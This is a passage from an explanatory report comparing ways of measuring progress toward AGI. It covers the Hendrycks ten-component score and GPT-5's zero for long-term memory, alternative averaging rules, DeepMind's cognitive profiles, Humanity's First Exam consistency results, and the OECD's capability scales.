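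Theory of mind, or understanding what other people think, is worth another 2 points. In one item, a shopper picks up a can with mouldy crisps inside, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. Planning and adaptation are worth 1 point each. The adaptation test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player works out a hidden sorting rule from feedback on each move, and the rule then changes without warning. A system passes with fewer than 15 errors.

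GPT-5 lost 2 points on induction and 1 on adaptation. It may have struggled with induction because it had trouble seeing the problems rather than reasoning about them. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja (also a co-author of "A Definition of AGI") and Hiscott report that the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher on matrices described in words than on the original images. If they are right, GPT-5 lost points for poor vision under reasoning as well as under visual processing.

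Speed consists of ten tests worth 1 point each, and a system passes each by matching the average well-educated adult. Tasks include saying "hello" immediately after reading an instruction, naming the colour of an image, and drawing as many circles as possible with a virtual mouse in 30 seconds. Time that a model spends "thinking" counts against it. Both models passed only the reading, writing and arithmetic tests.

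Many of the tests are pass or fail, which can hide progress. Four of the ten retrieval points depend on avoiding hallucinations, confident statements the model made up. To earn them, a system must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of very specific factual questions, without searching the internet. Khoja and Hiscott put GPT-5's rate above 30%. A successor with a 6% rate would be far more reliable but would still earn none of these four points.

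### Why memory storage scored zero

Long-term memory storage was the only component in which GPT-5 scored zero. In one test, the tester introduces several fictional people, each with a name, age, job and hobby, and after "48 hours' worth of experiences" asks which of them is the botanist. In another, the system reads a new 3,000-word short story and must explain its main events and the characters' motives two days later. Given a list of 10 to 20 words, it must recall at least 90% of them and add almost none of its own. Some tests come a week later, such as using a dataset-cleaning procedure that the user taught the system. All the tests take place in a new session with external tools switched off.

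GPT-5 failed this criterion because its developers froze its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, when training ended. Conversations don't change the weights, so each new conversation starts from the same place. *Continual Learning*, an essay on this criterion, gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week.

Users often don't notice this problem because developers have found ways around it. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. The most common is a long context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once. A programmer can paste an entire codebase into it, and the model will seem to remember the project, but it is using working memory in place of long-term storage. This is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and doesn't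 work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Testing the model in a new session removes this workaround.

The other common workaround is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up facts on the internet or in a database and adds them to its context before it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this masks both the model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training and its lack of a lasting, updatable record of its own experiences. A database of private documents helps with the second weakness, but they don't consider it a substitute for memory that is part of how a system learns. They suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

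GPT-5's products less clearly deserved a zero. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* points out that ChatGPT already has a form of memory, which makes it debatable to call memory missing. The rules ban external tools, such as internet search, but don't specify whether a product's own notes about a user count as a tool or as part of the system. One test is to remember, a week later, that the user always wants the Oxford comma. Saved notes could well be enough for that, though they would help less with redrawing a circuit diagram. Burnell and colleagues would grade a system with everything its users get, so a tester who followed their approach might award a point or two.

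### Have 2026 systems closed the gap?

No 2026 model has an official score. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. CAIS tests newer models, and its *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard that ranks them by average scores on three sets of benchmarks, for text, vision and risk, but those averages can't be converted into scores for the ten components.

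The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is indirect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organization's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra came close to a perfect score on that test only when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. The software around the model therefore supplied much of the memory, and did so within a test, not over several days of unrelated work. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 an AGI, reports that Astra invents its own notation to solve a problem but discards it after use and can't build on it in later tasks.

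Better harnesses have made the lack of memory less limiting, but neither result shows that a model stores what it learns. Testing this directly would require running the 48-hour tests on Astra twice, once with its saved notes and once without.

Other components may have gaps too. The visual tests include counting the people in a picture, and Astra did badly at counting in Su and colleagues' study. That study left out questions that models found easy, so the result is only weak evidence that Astra would lose points on that test.

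Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote in a note to their article that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast.

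### What averaging hides

The total score is the arithmetic mean of ten equally weighted components, so a system could score 90% with no long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example, say such a system would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which is hard to reconcile with using an average.

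A geometric mean is stricter. It multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

G = (s<sub>1</sub> × s<sub>2</sub> × … × s<sub>10</sub>)<sup>1/10</sup>

If any score is zero, the product is zero, and so is the geometric mean. GPT-5 therefore gets 0% by this rule, compared with 57% by the other. The table shows what would happen if only GPT-5's memory storage improved. Each component is shown as a percentage of its maximum.

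| Memory storage | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Weakest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (actual) | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 58% | 48.5% | 10% |
| 30% | 60% | 54.2% | 30% |
| 100% | 67% | 61.1% | 30% (speed) |

The arithmetic mean barely changes between no memory and a little, while the geometric mean changes too much. With the geometric mean, a single point for memory, perhaps for remembering to use the Oxford comma, would raise GPT-5's score from 0% to 48.5%. Going from one memory point to all ten would add less than 13 percentage points. Deciding whether saved notes count as an external tool would therefore affect the score more than almost anything else GPT-5 can do.

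Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise that covers a whole range of rules. It uses the generalised mean:

M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>10</sub><sup>p</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/p</sup>

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. Fourati calculates M<sub>p</sub> for every p between −1 and 1 and takes the average, so a system does well only if its score holds up as the rule gets stricter. The results use the 58% version of GPT-5's score:

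| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% instead of zero because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that the formula still works. The 16% corresponds to using one millionth of full marks. Using one hundredth would have given 39%. The choice of number also affects the coherence score, so 24% is less exact than it looks.

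Fourati also simulates a model that matches GPT-5 except for a 30% score on memory storage. By the formula, its arithmetic mean rises only from 58% to 61%, but its coherence score more than doubles, from 24% to about 55%. The measure is good at showing which weakness to fix first. But it gives far more weight to the first few points in a component with a score of zero than to any others, and remembering a little probably wouldn't make a system twice as general.

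As support, Fourati notes that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is similarly close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability measure different things, and with only two models, each compared on a different benchmark, the scores could easily match by chance.

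A better argument is that the component scores are themselves averages. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning includes a zero for adaptation, and a weighted geometric mean of the same subtests gives 19%. Fourati therefore regards even the coherence score as optimistic. But adaptation is worth only one of the ten reasoning points and is tested by a single card game. GPT-5 also has no stored memory at all, whereas many of its other zeros mean only that it missed a pass mark. It got zero for visual reasoning, for example, although Khoja and Hiscott report that it scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, one of the tests for that ability. A rule that penalizes zeros severely needs to distinguish these cases.

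The dispute matters less near the top of the scale. A system with full marks in everything scores 100% under every rule, so the definition of AGI is the same under all of them. Even Khoja's threshold of 95% limits how severe a gap can be, since a system with nine perfect components must score at least 50% on the tenth. The rules differ mainly in how far from AGI they place a system with abilities as uneven as GPT-5's, and people who quote "57% of the way to AGI" are relying on that part of the scale.

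### Objections to the test itself

Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the ten components equally to reward breadth, but concede that other weights could be reasonable. With equal weights, GPT-5's score depends on how the same abilities are grouped into components. Counting knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics as one component of eight would lower the score from 57% to 47%. Merging the two kinds of long-term memory into one component of nine would raise it to 61%.

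Critics also question whether tests designed for people measure the same abilities in machines. Factor analysis shows which abilities go together in humans. A person with full marks in mathematics will almost certainly remember a conversation from two days ago, but GPT-5 gets full marks and shows no sign of such memory. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. Reasoning tests strongly predict people's scores on other cognitive tests, but the researchers don't assume the same of AI, which is one reason they give reasoning no extra weight. They treat the matrices as a direct measure of one kind of reasoning, not as a sign of overall intelligence.

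That reply is sensible, but it loses some of the support the human theory was supposed to provide. The theory still works as a checklist of what a human-level mind should be able to do, but it can't show that these ten components are the right way to divide a machine's abilities, or that a weakness in one will limit the others.

Some items also fit machines awkwardly. Generating images and video is worth 3 points, though most people can't produce a realistic picture without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the test as a proxy for imagination. Speed is worth as much as reasoning, and a company could raise the speed score by running the same model on faster chips.

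Only some of the pass marks come from measured human performance, such as the 86% for deduction and the error rates for transcribing speech. Others are round numbers. The marks also correspond to different levels of human ability, although the definition refers to a single "well-educated adult". Visual reasoning requires more than 80% on SPACE, but people averaged 88.9% on the part that Khoja and Hiscott cite, so a system could pass while doing worse than the average person. The standard is higher elsewhere. Full marks for induction require the 90th percentile, and the top mark on an Advanced Placement exam often puts a candidate at about the 80th percentile or above among those who took it.

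Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone "highly proficient" in all the areas tested, not just anyone with a degree. Many graduates would lose points on competition algebra and multivariable calculus. The paper doesn't report giving the full set of tests to any group of people, so nobody knows what a typical well-educated adult would score. GPT-5's score of 57% compares it with a list of pass marks, and the gap between GPT-5 and an actual person could be smaller.

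Graders can disagree as well. Hendrycks and colleagues specified tasks instead of a fixed dataset so that testers can use the best tests available and reword questions that a model may have seen in training. They expect different people to arrive at different totals and leave readers to decide whose judgement is reasonable. Specifying tasks protects the definition from saturation, but a difference of a few points between two models could come from different tests or graders. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults, which would at least replace the imagined well-educated adult with measurements of real people.

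## Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a proposal to give each AI system a cognitive profile, which would show the percentage of a large sample of adults that the system outperforms in each of ten abilities. Meredith Ringel Morris, Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both this proposal and the earlier matrix of levels.

### The ten faculties

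Burnell and colleagues chose the ten abilities, which they call faculties, from research in psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are basic, and the other two are composites that draw on several of the eight.

| Faculty | What it covers | An ability within it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | taking in images, sound and text | counting the objects in a scene |
| Generation | producing text, speech and actions | operating a computer |
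| Attention | focusing on what matters | ignoring distractions |
| Learning | acquiring knowledge and skills | picking up a skill by watching someone |
| Memory | keeping information over time | remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | drawing valid conclusions | finding the likeliest explanation for some observations |
| Metacognition | knowing and managing one's own thinking | judging how likely an answer is to be right |
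| Executive functions | pursuing a goal | suppressing a habit that no longer helps |
| Problem solving (composite) | finding solutions in a particular domain | devising a scientific experiment |
| Social cognition (composite) | understanding and responding to people | negotiating |

DeepMind's list gives much less prominence to school subjects than the ten-part score, in which knowledge, literacy and mathematics account for 30 of the 100 points. DeepMind includes knowledge under memory, and mathematics under reasoning and problem solving. It also gives a separate faculty to understanding other people's thoughts, which is worth 2 points in the ten-part score.

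Learning and memory are separate faculties because a system can fail at either one alone. It might recall old facts but be unable to take in a correction, which is a learning problem, or take in the correction but lose it by the next day, which is a memory problem. Speed is not a separate faculty because it depends partly on hardware, and Burnell and colleagues would measure it across all ten faculties. They also leave out creativity and propensities.

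Google DeepMind presents its list of faculties as a hypothesis. A system that can't plan will probably struggle with long projects, for example, but DeepMind acknowledges that researchers still have to show how weakness in each faculty affects real work. A company that wants to use a system for a particular job should therefore test it on that job as well.

### From tasks to a profile

The protocol has three stages. First, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. They keep the tasks private because a model trained on a question may recall the answer instead of working it out. An independent third party audits the tasks and the results. The tasks vary in format and in how hard people find them. Second, a large sample of adults does the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Third, the testers calculate a score in each faculty for every person and for the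 system, and see where the system's score falls among the people's scores.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, and a single total could hide that weakness. A total would also count some weaknesses twice because the ten faculties overlap. Poor planning, for example, would lower a system's scores in both executive functions and problem solving. A profile shows both low scores, so a reader can look for a common cause.

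Burnell and colleagues describe the profiles of three hypothetical systems. They don't give the profiles level names or say which one would make a system an AGI.

One profile covers any system that scores below the human median in at least one of the ten faculties. Such a system has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. A single score below the median is enough to reject a claim that the system matches the generality of human intelligence, even if its other nine scores are excellent. But the profile includes very different systems, from one that narrowly misses the median in attention to one that does badly at everything.

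Another system scores above the median in all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues conclude that it can match at least half of the sample and will probably do well in many real situations. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system doesn't outperform the same half of the people each time. If people's scores in the ten faculties were unrelated, a system only just above every median would outperform just one person in 1,024 (2<sup>10</sup>) in all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, however. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, the system would outperform about 9% of people in all ten. Another 9% would outperform it in all ten, and the remaining 82% would be better in some faculties and worse in others.

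The last system reaches the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. At most 1% of people outperform it in each faculty, so at most 10% outperform it in at least one, and it matches or outperforms at least 90% of people in all ten. Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability. They considered requiring the system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum score is hard to estimate.

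Measurement error matters more when a system must reach a minimum in all ten faculties. If each result had an independent 5% chance of wrongly placing a system below the median, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 40% (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). Burnell and colleagues therefore want testers to report the uncertainty in every score, whether it comes from poor tasks, tests that measure the wrong ability, or random variation in a model's answers.

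### Turning answers into a faculty score

The simplest way to score a faculty is to combine the results of its tasks, for example by averaging them. An average gives every question the same weight, even one that weak and strong test-takers answer equally well. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item-response theory, a statistical method common in educational testing, could give more robust results. It estimates the properties of the questions and the abilities of the test-takers at the same time. In one common version, the probability of a correct answer is:

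P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Someone whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance if a is 1 and an 88% chance if a is 2. A computer finds the values of θ, b and a that best fit everyone's answers.

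In this version, a correct answer counts towards the ability estimate in proportion to the question's discrimination, a, so a question with a discrimination of 2 has four times the weight of one with 0.5. Two systems that each answer six of ten questions correctly can therefore get different scores. The method also puts all questions on one scale of difficulty, which lets testers replace saturated questions and still compare new systems with old ones, as long as the old and new sets of questions share enough material to link them.

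Kelly and colleagues used this version to decide which questions from Humanity's First Exam to publish. They fitted it to 84,864 graded answers, grouped the original questions by subject and difficulty, and chose those with the highest discrimination in each group. The published questions, a fifth of the exam, rank models in nearly the same order as the whole exam (rank correlation 0.97).

Using the method on people and machines together is riskier, because the formula gives each question a single difficulty for everyone. In Kelly and colleagues' study, people did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people but among the hardest for models. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy correlated at −0.64, so what was harder for people tended to be easier for models. The researchers had selected questions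 that models sometimes fail, which may exaggerate the contrast. Even so, testers would need to check that a question works the same way for both groups before using it to rank a system among people.

### Which adults to compare with

Burnell and colleagues chose a representative sample of adults to capture the full range of human ability. The adults must have an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States, because real situations often require knowledge that people gain in school and as adults. The 2023 levels instead use skilled adults as the comparison group for every level above Emerging.

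The choice matters because the taxonomy includes specialist knowledge, such as law, medicine and finance. Suppose a system answers 62 out of 100 accounting questions correctly, and testers compare it with two groups. The percentile thresholds from the 2023 matrix then give it two different grades:

| | Representative adults | Practising accountants |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,000 | 200 |
| People who score below 62 | 960 | 30 |
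| System's percentile | 96th | 15th |
| Grade | Expert | Emerging |

The system is far better at accounting than most people but worse than most accountants. An employer who wants to replace an accountant needs the comparison with accountants. The comparison with people in general is better for judging whether a system has the general abilities of an ordinary adult. It is also more practical, since testers can use the same sample of people for hundreds of tasks and don't have to decide who counts as skilled at each one.

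The two baselines give similar results for skills that nearly all adults have, such as counting the people in a picture. Switching from skilled to representative adults therefore raises a system's percentile mainly in specialist subjects, where current models are already strong. Percentiles change little in the everyday skills where they are weak, so the system's profile becomes more jagged.

The education requirement makes the standard somewhat higher than "the median human". If it excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of adults, the median of the rest would be at the 60th percentile of all adults. The real effect would be smaller, because some people who left school early would score well. It would also depend on the country, which Burnell and colleagues don't specify.

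Testing people can correct designers' assumptions about what is easy. Kelly and colleagues found that people got about a fifth of the researchers' original questions wrong. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty. A designer who assumed people would get full marks would have set the human standard too high. Sample size also matters, particularly at the top. Only one person in a sample of 100 would be above the 99th percentile, so that person having an unusually good or bad day could change a system's grade.

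### The missing tests

Carrying out the whole protocol requires better tests than now exist. Burnell and colleagues say that useful tests exist for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but that large gaps remain in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are also public, so their questions may be in models' training data.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, found a similar gap in the tests that AI companies published with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. They argue that text and images rarely record the thinking behind what people do, which makes abilities such as metacognition hard to train and test. For example, when they asked leading models to build an app for practising simple chess endgames, the models wrote sophisticated code for the board but often filled it with invalid positions. Claude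 Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had already loaded chess software that could have checked the positions, but kept using the same failed approach. Testing only whether the code ran would not have revealed these failures.

Google DeepMind tried to fill the gaps with a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Burnell and colleagues announced that entrants would have from 17 March to 16 April 2026 to design tests for learning, metacognition, attention, social cognition and executive functions. The $200,000 in prizes consisted of two $10,000 awards for each faculty and four grand prizes of $25,000.

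The blogger zxsimon's *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions. It consists of simple games whose winning strategy depends on planning and flexibility. In one set, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the goal changes, which may require a new strategy. A Claude Haiku model spent five days of game time on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It called this a critical mistake, then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. The other set is a simplified Pokémon battle where the player must discover which creatures are effective against which. Qwen3-30B, a small Chinese model, found an ideal match-up on its third turn but spent about ten more turns rechecking worse ones. By then the rules had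 reversed, and it failed to adapt.

These failures look like the weaknesses the games are meant to detect, but a Turn Bench score is hard to interpret as a measure of executive functions in general. zxsimon points out that the score also depends on how the model is prompted, that Turn Bench doesn't closely resemble real work, and that its results haven't been shown to be stable across different prompts. Only five people tried the games, and they found them easy, but five people are too few to show where a model would rank among adults.

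zxsimon also considered using bets to test metacognition, since a model's stated confidence may have no connection with how it acts. Suppose a model can either decline a question or answer it, gaining $1 if it is right and losing $4 if it is wrong. If p is its chance of being right, answering gains it p − 4(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive only when p is above 80%. A model that answers is therefore acting as if it were more than 80% confident, assuming that it wants to maximise its average winnings. If it turns out to be right on only 60% of the questions it accepts, it is overconfident.

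Less is clear about the grand prizes. According to the nocode.tech opinion column *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, one went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The column also repeats complaints from an online forum that AI wrote another winning entry, but it doesn't identify the entry or give evidence.

Profiling a real system would require good tests for all ten faculties and results on each test from a representative sample of adults. Turn Bench covers only part of one faculty and has almost no human data. The profiles that Burnell and colleagues published are illustrations and do not report measurements.

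### Right once or right every time

Burnell and colleagues treat variation between repeated attempts as a source of uncertainty in a score. Kelly and colleagues, whose team included Burnell, designed Humanity's First Exam mainly to measure consistency. Google DeepMind launched the exam on 24 November 2026. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the exam came with a three-week competition offering $50,000 for tasks that leading models still fail.

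Each model answered every question six times, and Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four of those attempts, chosen at random, would all be correct. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% on a single try, but only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts contain no error, so its chance of four correct answers is 33%. Kelly and colleagues then multiplied the results for the four similar questions in each of the exam's 136 families. A model that gets one question right five times out of six scores 33% for the whole family, even if it always gets the other three right.

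The other 13 models lost even more than the five best, whose 96% to 98% on a single try became an average of 86% on all sixteen. The table gives the results for a selection of models, at their highest tested reasoning settings:

| Model | Right at least once in four tries | Right on a single try | Right four times out of four | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
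| GPT-6 Astra | 98.0% | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 95.3% | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.2% | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85.4% | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's first three figures are almost identical, so it fails the same 2% of questions nearly every time, and trying again wouldn't help. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, often gets a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. These two problems need different remedies, but you can't tell them apart from a single-try score.

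Even repeatable failures don't necessarily mean that a model lacks a whole ability. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the four-question families with any errors had them on only one question. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, but models rarely failed the other three questions. A tester who used only one question from each family could easily miss such a failure or mistake it for a general weakness.

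Consistency is also more sensitive to test settings than single-try accuracy is. When Kelly and colleagues reduced GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort from very high to low, its single-try score fell from 97.8% to 94.9%, but its score on the strictest measure fell by 18 points, to 74.3%. Refusals can also affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0% if its refusals had counted as correct, so part of its shortfall comes from its tendency to refuse rather than a lack of ability.

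A level should rest on consistent performance, because people use it to decide what they can trust a system to do. Small error rates add up over a long task. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete 20 steps without error only 54% of the time if its errors were independent. Mineault and colleagues found that errors in leading models don't accumulate quite that simply, but that requiring higher reliability still greatly shortens the tasks a model can complete. They estimate that the tasks recent models can complete 80% of the time are about a fifth as long as those they complete half the time. Mythos, an Anthropic model that succeeds on half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, would therefore succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about three hours.

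The main exception is work that is easy to check. If a computer can verify a mathematical proof, a model that finds the proof once in a hundred attempts is still useful, and its best result matters more than its usual one. For most other work, a designer would have to specify how many successes in a row a level requires. Sixteen is one possible choice, and requiring more can never raise a score.

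People would have to meet the same requirement, but Kelly and colleagues tested them only on single attempts. A person with their average accuracy of 90.8% who made errors at random would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. Asking people the same question four times would mostly test whether they remembered their first answer. It would be fairer to ask people and models each of the four similar questions once, and count a family as passed only if all four answers were right. The same person would then pass 68% of families, again assuming random errors. Until someone tests people this way, percentiles can be based only on single attempts, and testers should report the consistent score beside them.

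## The OECD's nine five-level scales

Google DeepMind's profiles depend on tests that mostly don't exist yet. The OECD avoided that problem by asking experts to match AI systems to written descriptions. In June 2025 it published its AI Capability Indicators, nine scales of five levels each, as a beta version open to criticism. The OECD also runs PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. *From PISA to AI*, a post by the team behind the scales, presents them as groundwork for "a PISA for AI", which would let governments judge what AI can do without interpreting technical benchmarks.

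The nine scales cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge (with learning and memory), vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence, which means acting independently in the physical world. The OECD included physical skills, which most definitions of AGI exclude, because it wanted to compare AI with everything people do at work. It decided against grading work tasks directly because a modern economy has thousands of them and each draws on several abilities.

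### How experts wrote and applied the levels

Over five years, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Some reviewers judged the whole framework, and others judged a single scale in their own field. The OECD's technical report also contains a draft scale for consciousness, which the beta version left out.

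Level 1 on each scale covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. The experts ordered the levels in between by difficulty for AI, with past achievements near the bottom and unsolved problems near the top. The OECD acknowledges that all nine ratings came out at level 2 or 3 partly because of how it built the scales. A rating of 3 out of 5 therefore doesn't mean that AI is 60% of the way to human ability. Experts using the same method in 2015 would have drawn the levels differently and probably still placed the AI of their day near the middle.

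To earn a rating, a system must "consistently and reliably" have most aspects of the ability described at that level. Elsewhere, the OECD writes that AI at a given level can reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level. The language rating shows that the experts applied the looser rule. They gave large language models a 3 even though the models reasoned poorly, made things up and couldn't learn from new experience. Under the stricter rule, those failings would have kept the models at level 2.

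The ratings rest on very different kinds of evidence. For metacognition, the experts estimated how much self-monitoring each question in three existing benchmarks required, then checked how language models did on those questions. For knowledge, learning and memory, they analysed how systems are designed and inferred what those systems could store and learn. The robotics ratings draw on published research, workshops and interviews.

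Experts can rate abilities that nobody knows how to test, and they can discount a high score on a flawed test. But their ratings depend on how they read phrases such as "moderately cluttered" or "nuanced". The scales are inconsistent about hallucination. The language and knowledge scales place solving it at level 5, while the metacognition scale places critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3. A 3 on one scale is also not equivalent to a 3 on another because, as the OECD concedes, some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

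### Vision, level by level

Vision is one of the better-tested abilities, since researchers have been building benchmarks for it for decades. The OECD's vision scale mainly measures how much variety a system can handle:

| Level | Variation it copes with | Range of tasks | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost none | one task, done nearly perfectly | reading barcodes or postcodes |
| 2 | some changes in lighting, camera position and objects | one specialised task | detecting faces, following a lane |
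| 3 | known variations, across several types of image | several subtasks, some at a human-like standard | the vision system of a high-end self-driving car |
| 4 | large changes in lighting, shape and appearance | many tasks, close to human level, improving with feedback | a robot that does varied kitchen jobs |
| 5 | anything a person could handle, including unfamiliar scenes | everything human vision can do | understanding any scene in real time |

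Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead, who wrote this scale, rated 120 applications from a database of more than 600, choosing ones that worked fairly reliably. Half were at level 2, three at level 4, and none at level 5. They also rated 32 component skills, such as locating objects and analysing motion, using published research, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT-4o. In both exercises, level 3 was the highest level at which any system was robust. ChatGPT-4o's answers added little, since they were probably based on the same research.

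The scale suits specialised products better than today's general models. GPT-6 Astra can answer questions about almost any kind of image, so it has the breadth that level 4 requires. But level 4 also requires performance close to a human's, and Astra counted poorly in Su and colleagues' study, which used questions chosen to be hard for models. An expert's judgement of whether Astra has "most aspects" of level 4 therefore depends on how much weight they give to counting.

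### The ratings of November 2024

The OECD's experts finalised these ratings in November 2024:

| Ability | Level | Leading systems at the time | What kept AI from the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | large language models such as GPT-4o | weak reasoning, hallucination |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | little grasp of social cues |
| Problem solving | 2 | planning programs that follow explicit logical rules | brittleness with problems in everyday language |
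| Creativity | 3 | the game-playing program AlphaZero | no adaptation to changing contexts |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | large language models | poor evaluation of their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | large language models | no learning through interaction |
| Vision | 3 | specialised vision systems | large changes in scene, learning from feedback |
| Manipulation | 2 | factory robot arms | clutter and unpredictable objects |
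| Robotic intelligence | 2 | delivery robots, industrial automation | multi-step tasks, working with people |

Each of the nine ratings describes the best AI available for that ability, and no single system earned them all. The creativity rating is based on AlphaZero, for example, and the language rating on chatbots. Language models alone would have rated lower, with a 2 for creativity and a 1 for the kinds of problem they could reliably solve. The ratings therefore can't be compared directly with GPT-5's score of 57%, which describes one model.

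The OECD suggests that level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. A system's lowest score would then decide whether it qualified. This standard would be stricter than the OECD's own description of AGI, which mentions only cognitive and social abilities. A system without a body could never meet it, and most people couldn't either, because level 5 for creativity requires work on a par with the world's best.

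### What a two-year lag does to the ratings

The ratings were already out of date when the OECD published them. *From PISA to AI* leaves reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 to the next edition, which the team promised for early 2026. In June 2026 the project page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, featured a new measure of how exposed occupations are to AI, but no revised ratings. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), which sets out four scenarios for governments, relied on the beta indicators.

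The OECD tied its scales to human abilities partly because these change little from one decade to the next, so the level descriptions should stay current for a long time. The ratings go out of date much faster. In December 2026, the level 2 rating for problem solving would still reflect systems from before most reasoning models, and experts' doubts about an early preview of o1.

An outdated rating is nearly always too low, because the best available system rarely gets worse. A regulator could therefore treat the 2024 levels as a rough minimum, provided the experts didn't rate the systems too generously. Some abilities, such as mathematics, have also improved faster than others. If manipulation has improved more slowly, the old table makes machines look more evenly capable than they are.

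The OECD's plans include some faster methods. It wanted to recruit a panel of experts in 2025 and survey them every month from 2026. It also opened an online repository where researchers can submit tests. A monthly survey would show when experts had changed their minds, though it wouldn't make the judgements more objective. New tests for the levels that lack them would take longer, and their development was due to begin in 2027.

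### Creativity as a criterion

Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi wrote the creativity scale, drawing on cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's work on human creativity. The lower levels add the criteria of value, novelty and surprise one at a time, and the upper levels also concern how the system works. The OECD notes that no comprehensive benchmark for creativity exists.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
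|---|---|---|
| 1 | produces useful work by imitation, like a cover band | substituting an ingredient in a recipe |
| 2 | produces work that is useful and new | a story that blends science fiction with the historical novel |
| 3 | also surprises people, and carries ideas across domains | winning a video game with an unexpected strategy |
| 4 | refines its work to suit a changing context, about as well as the general population | a funny and personal wedding speech |
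| 5 | chooses its own goals, criticises its own work and transforms a field | a fashion style that dominates the market |

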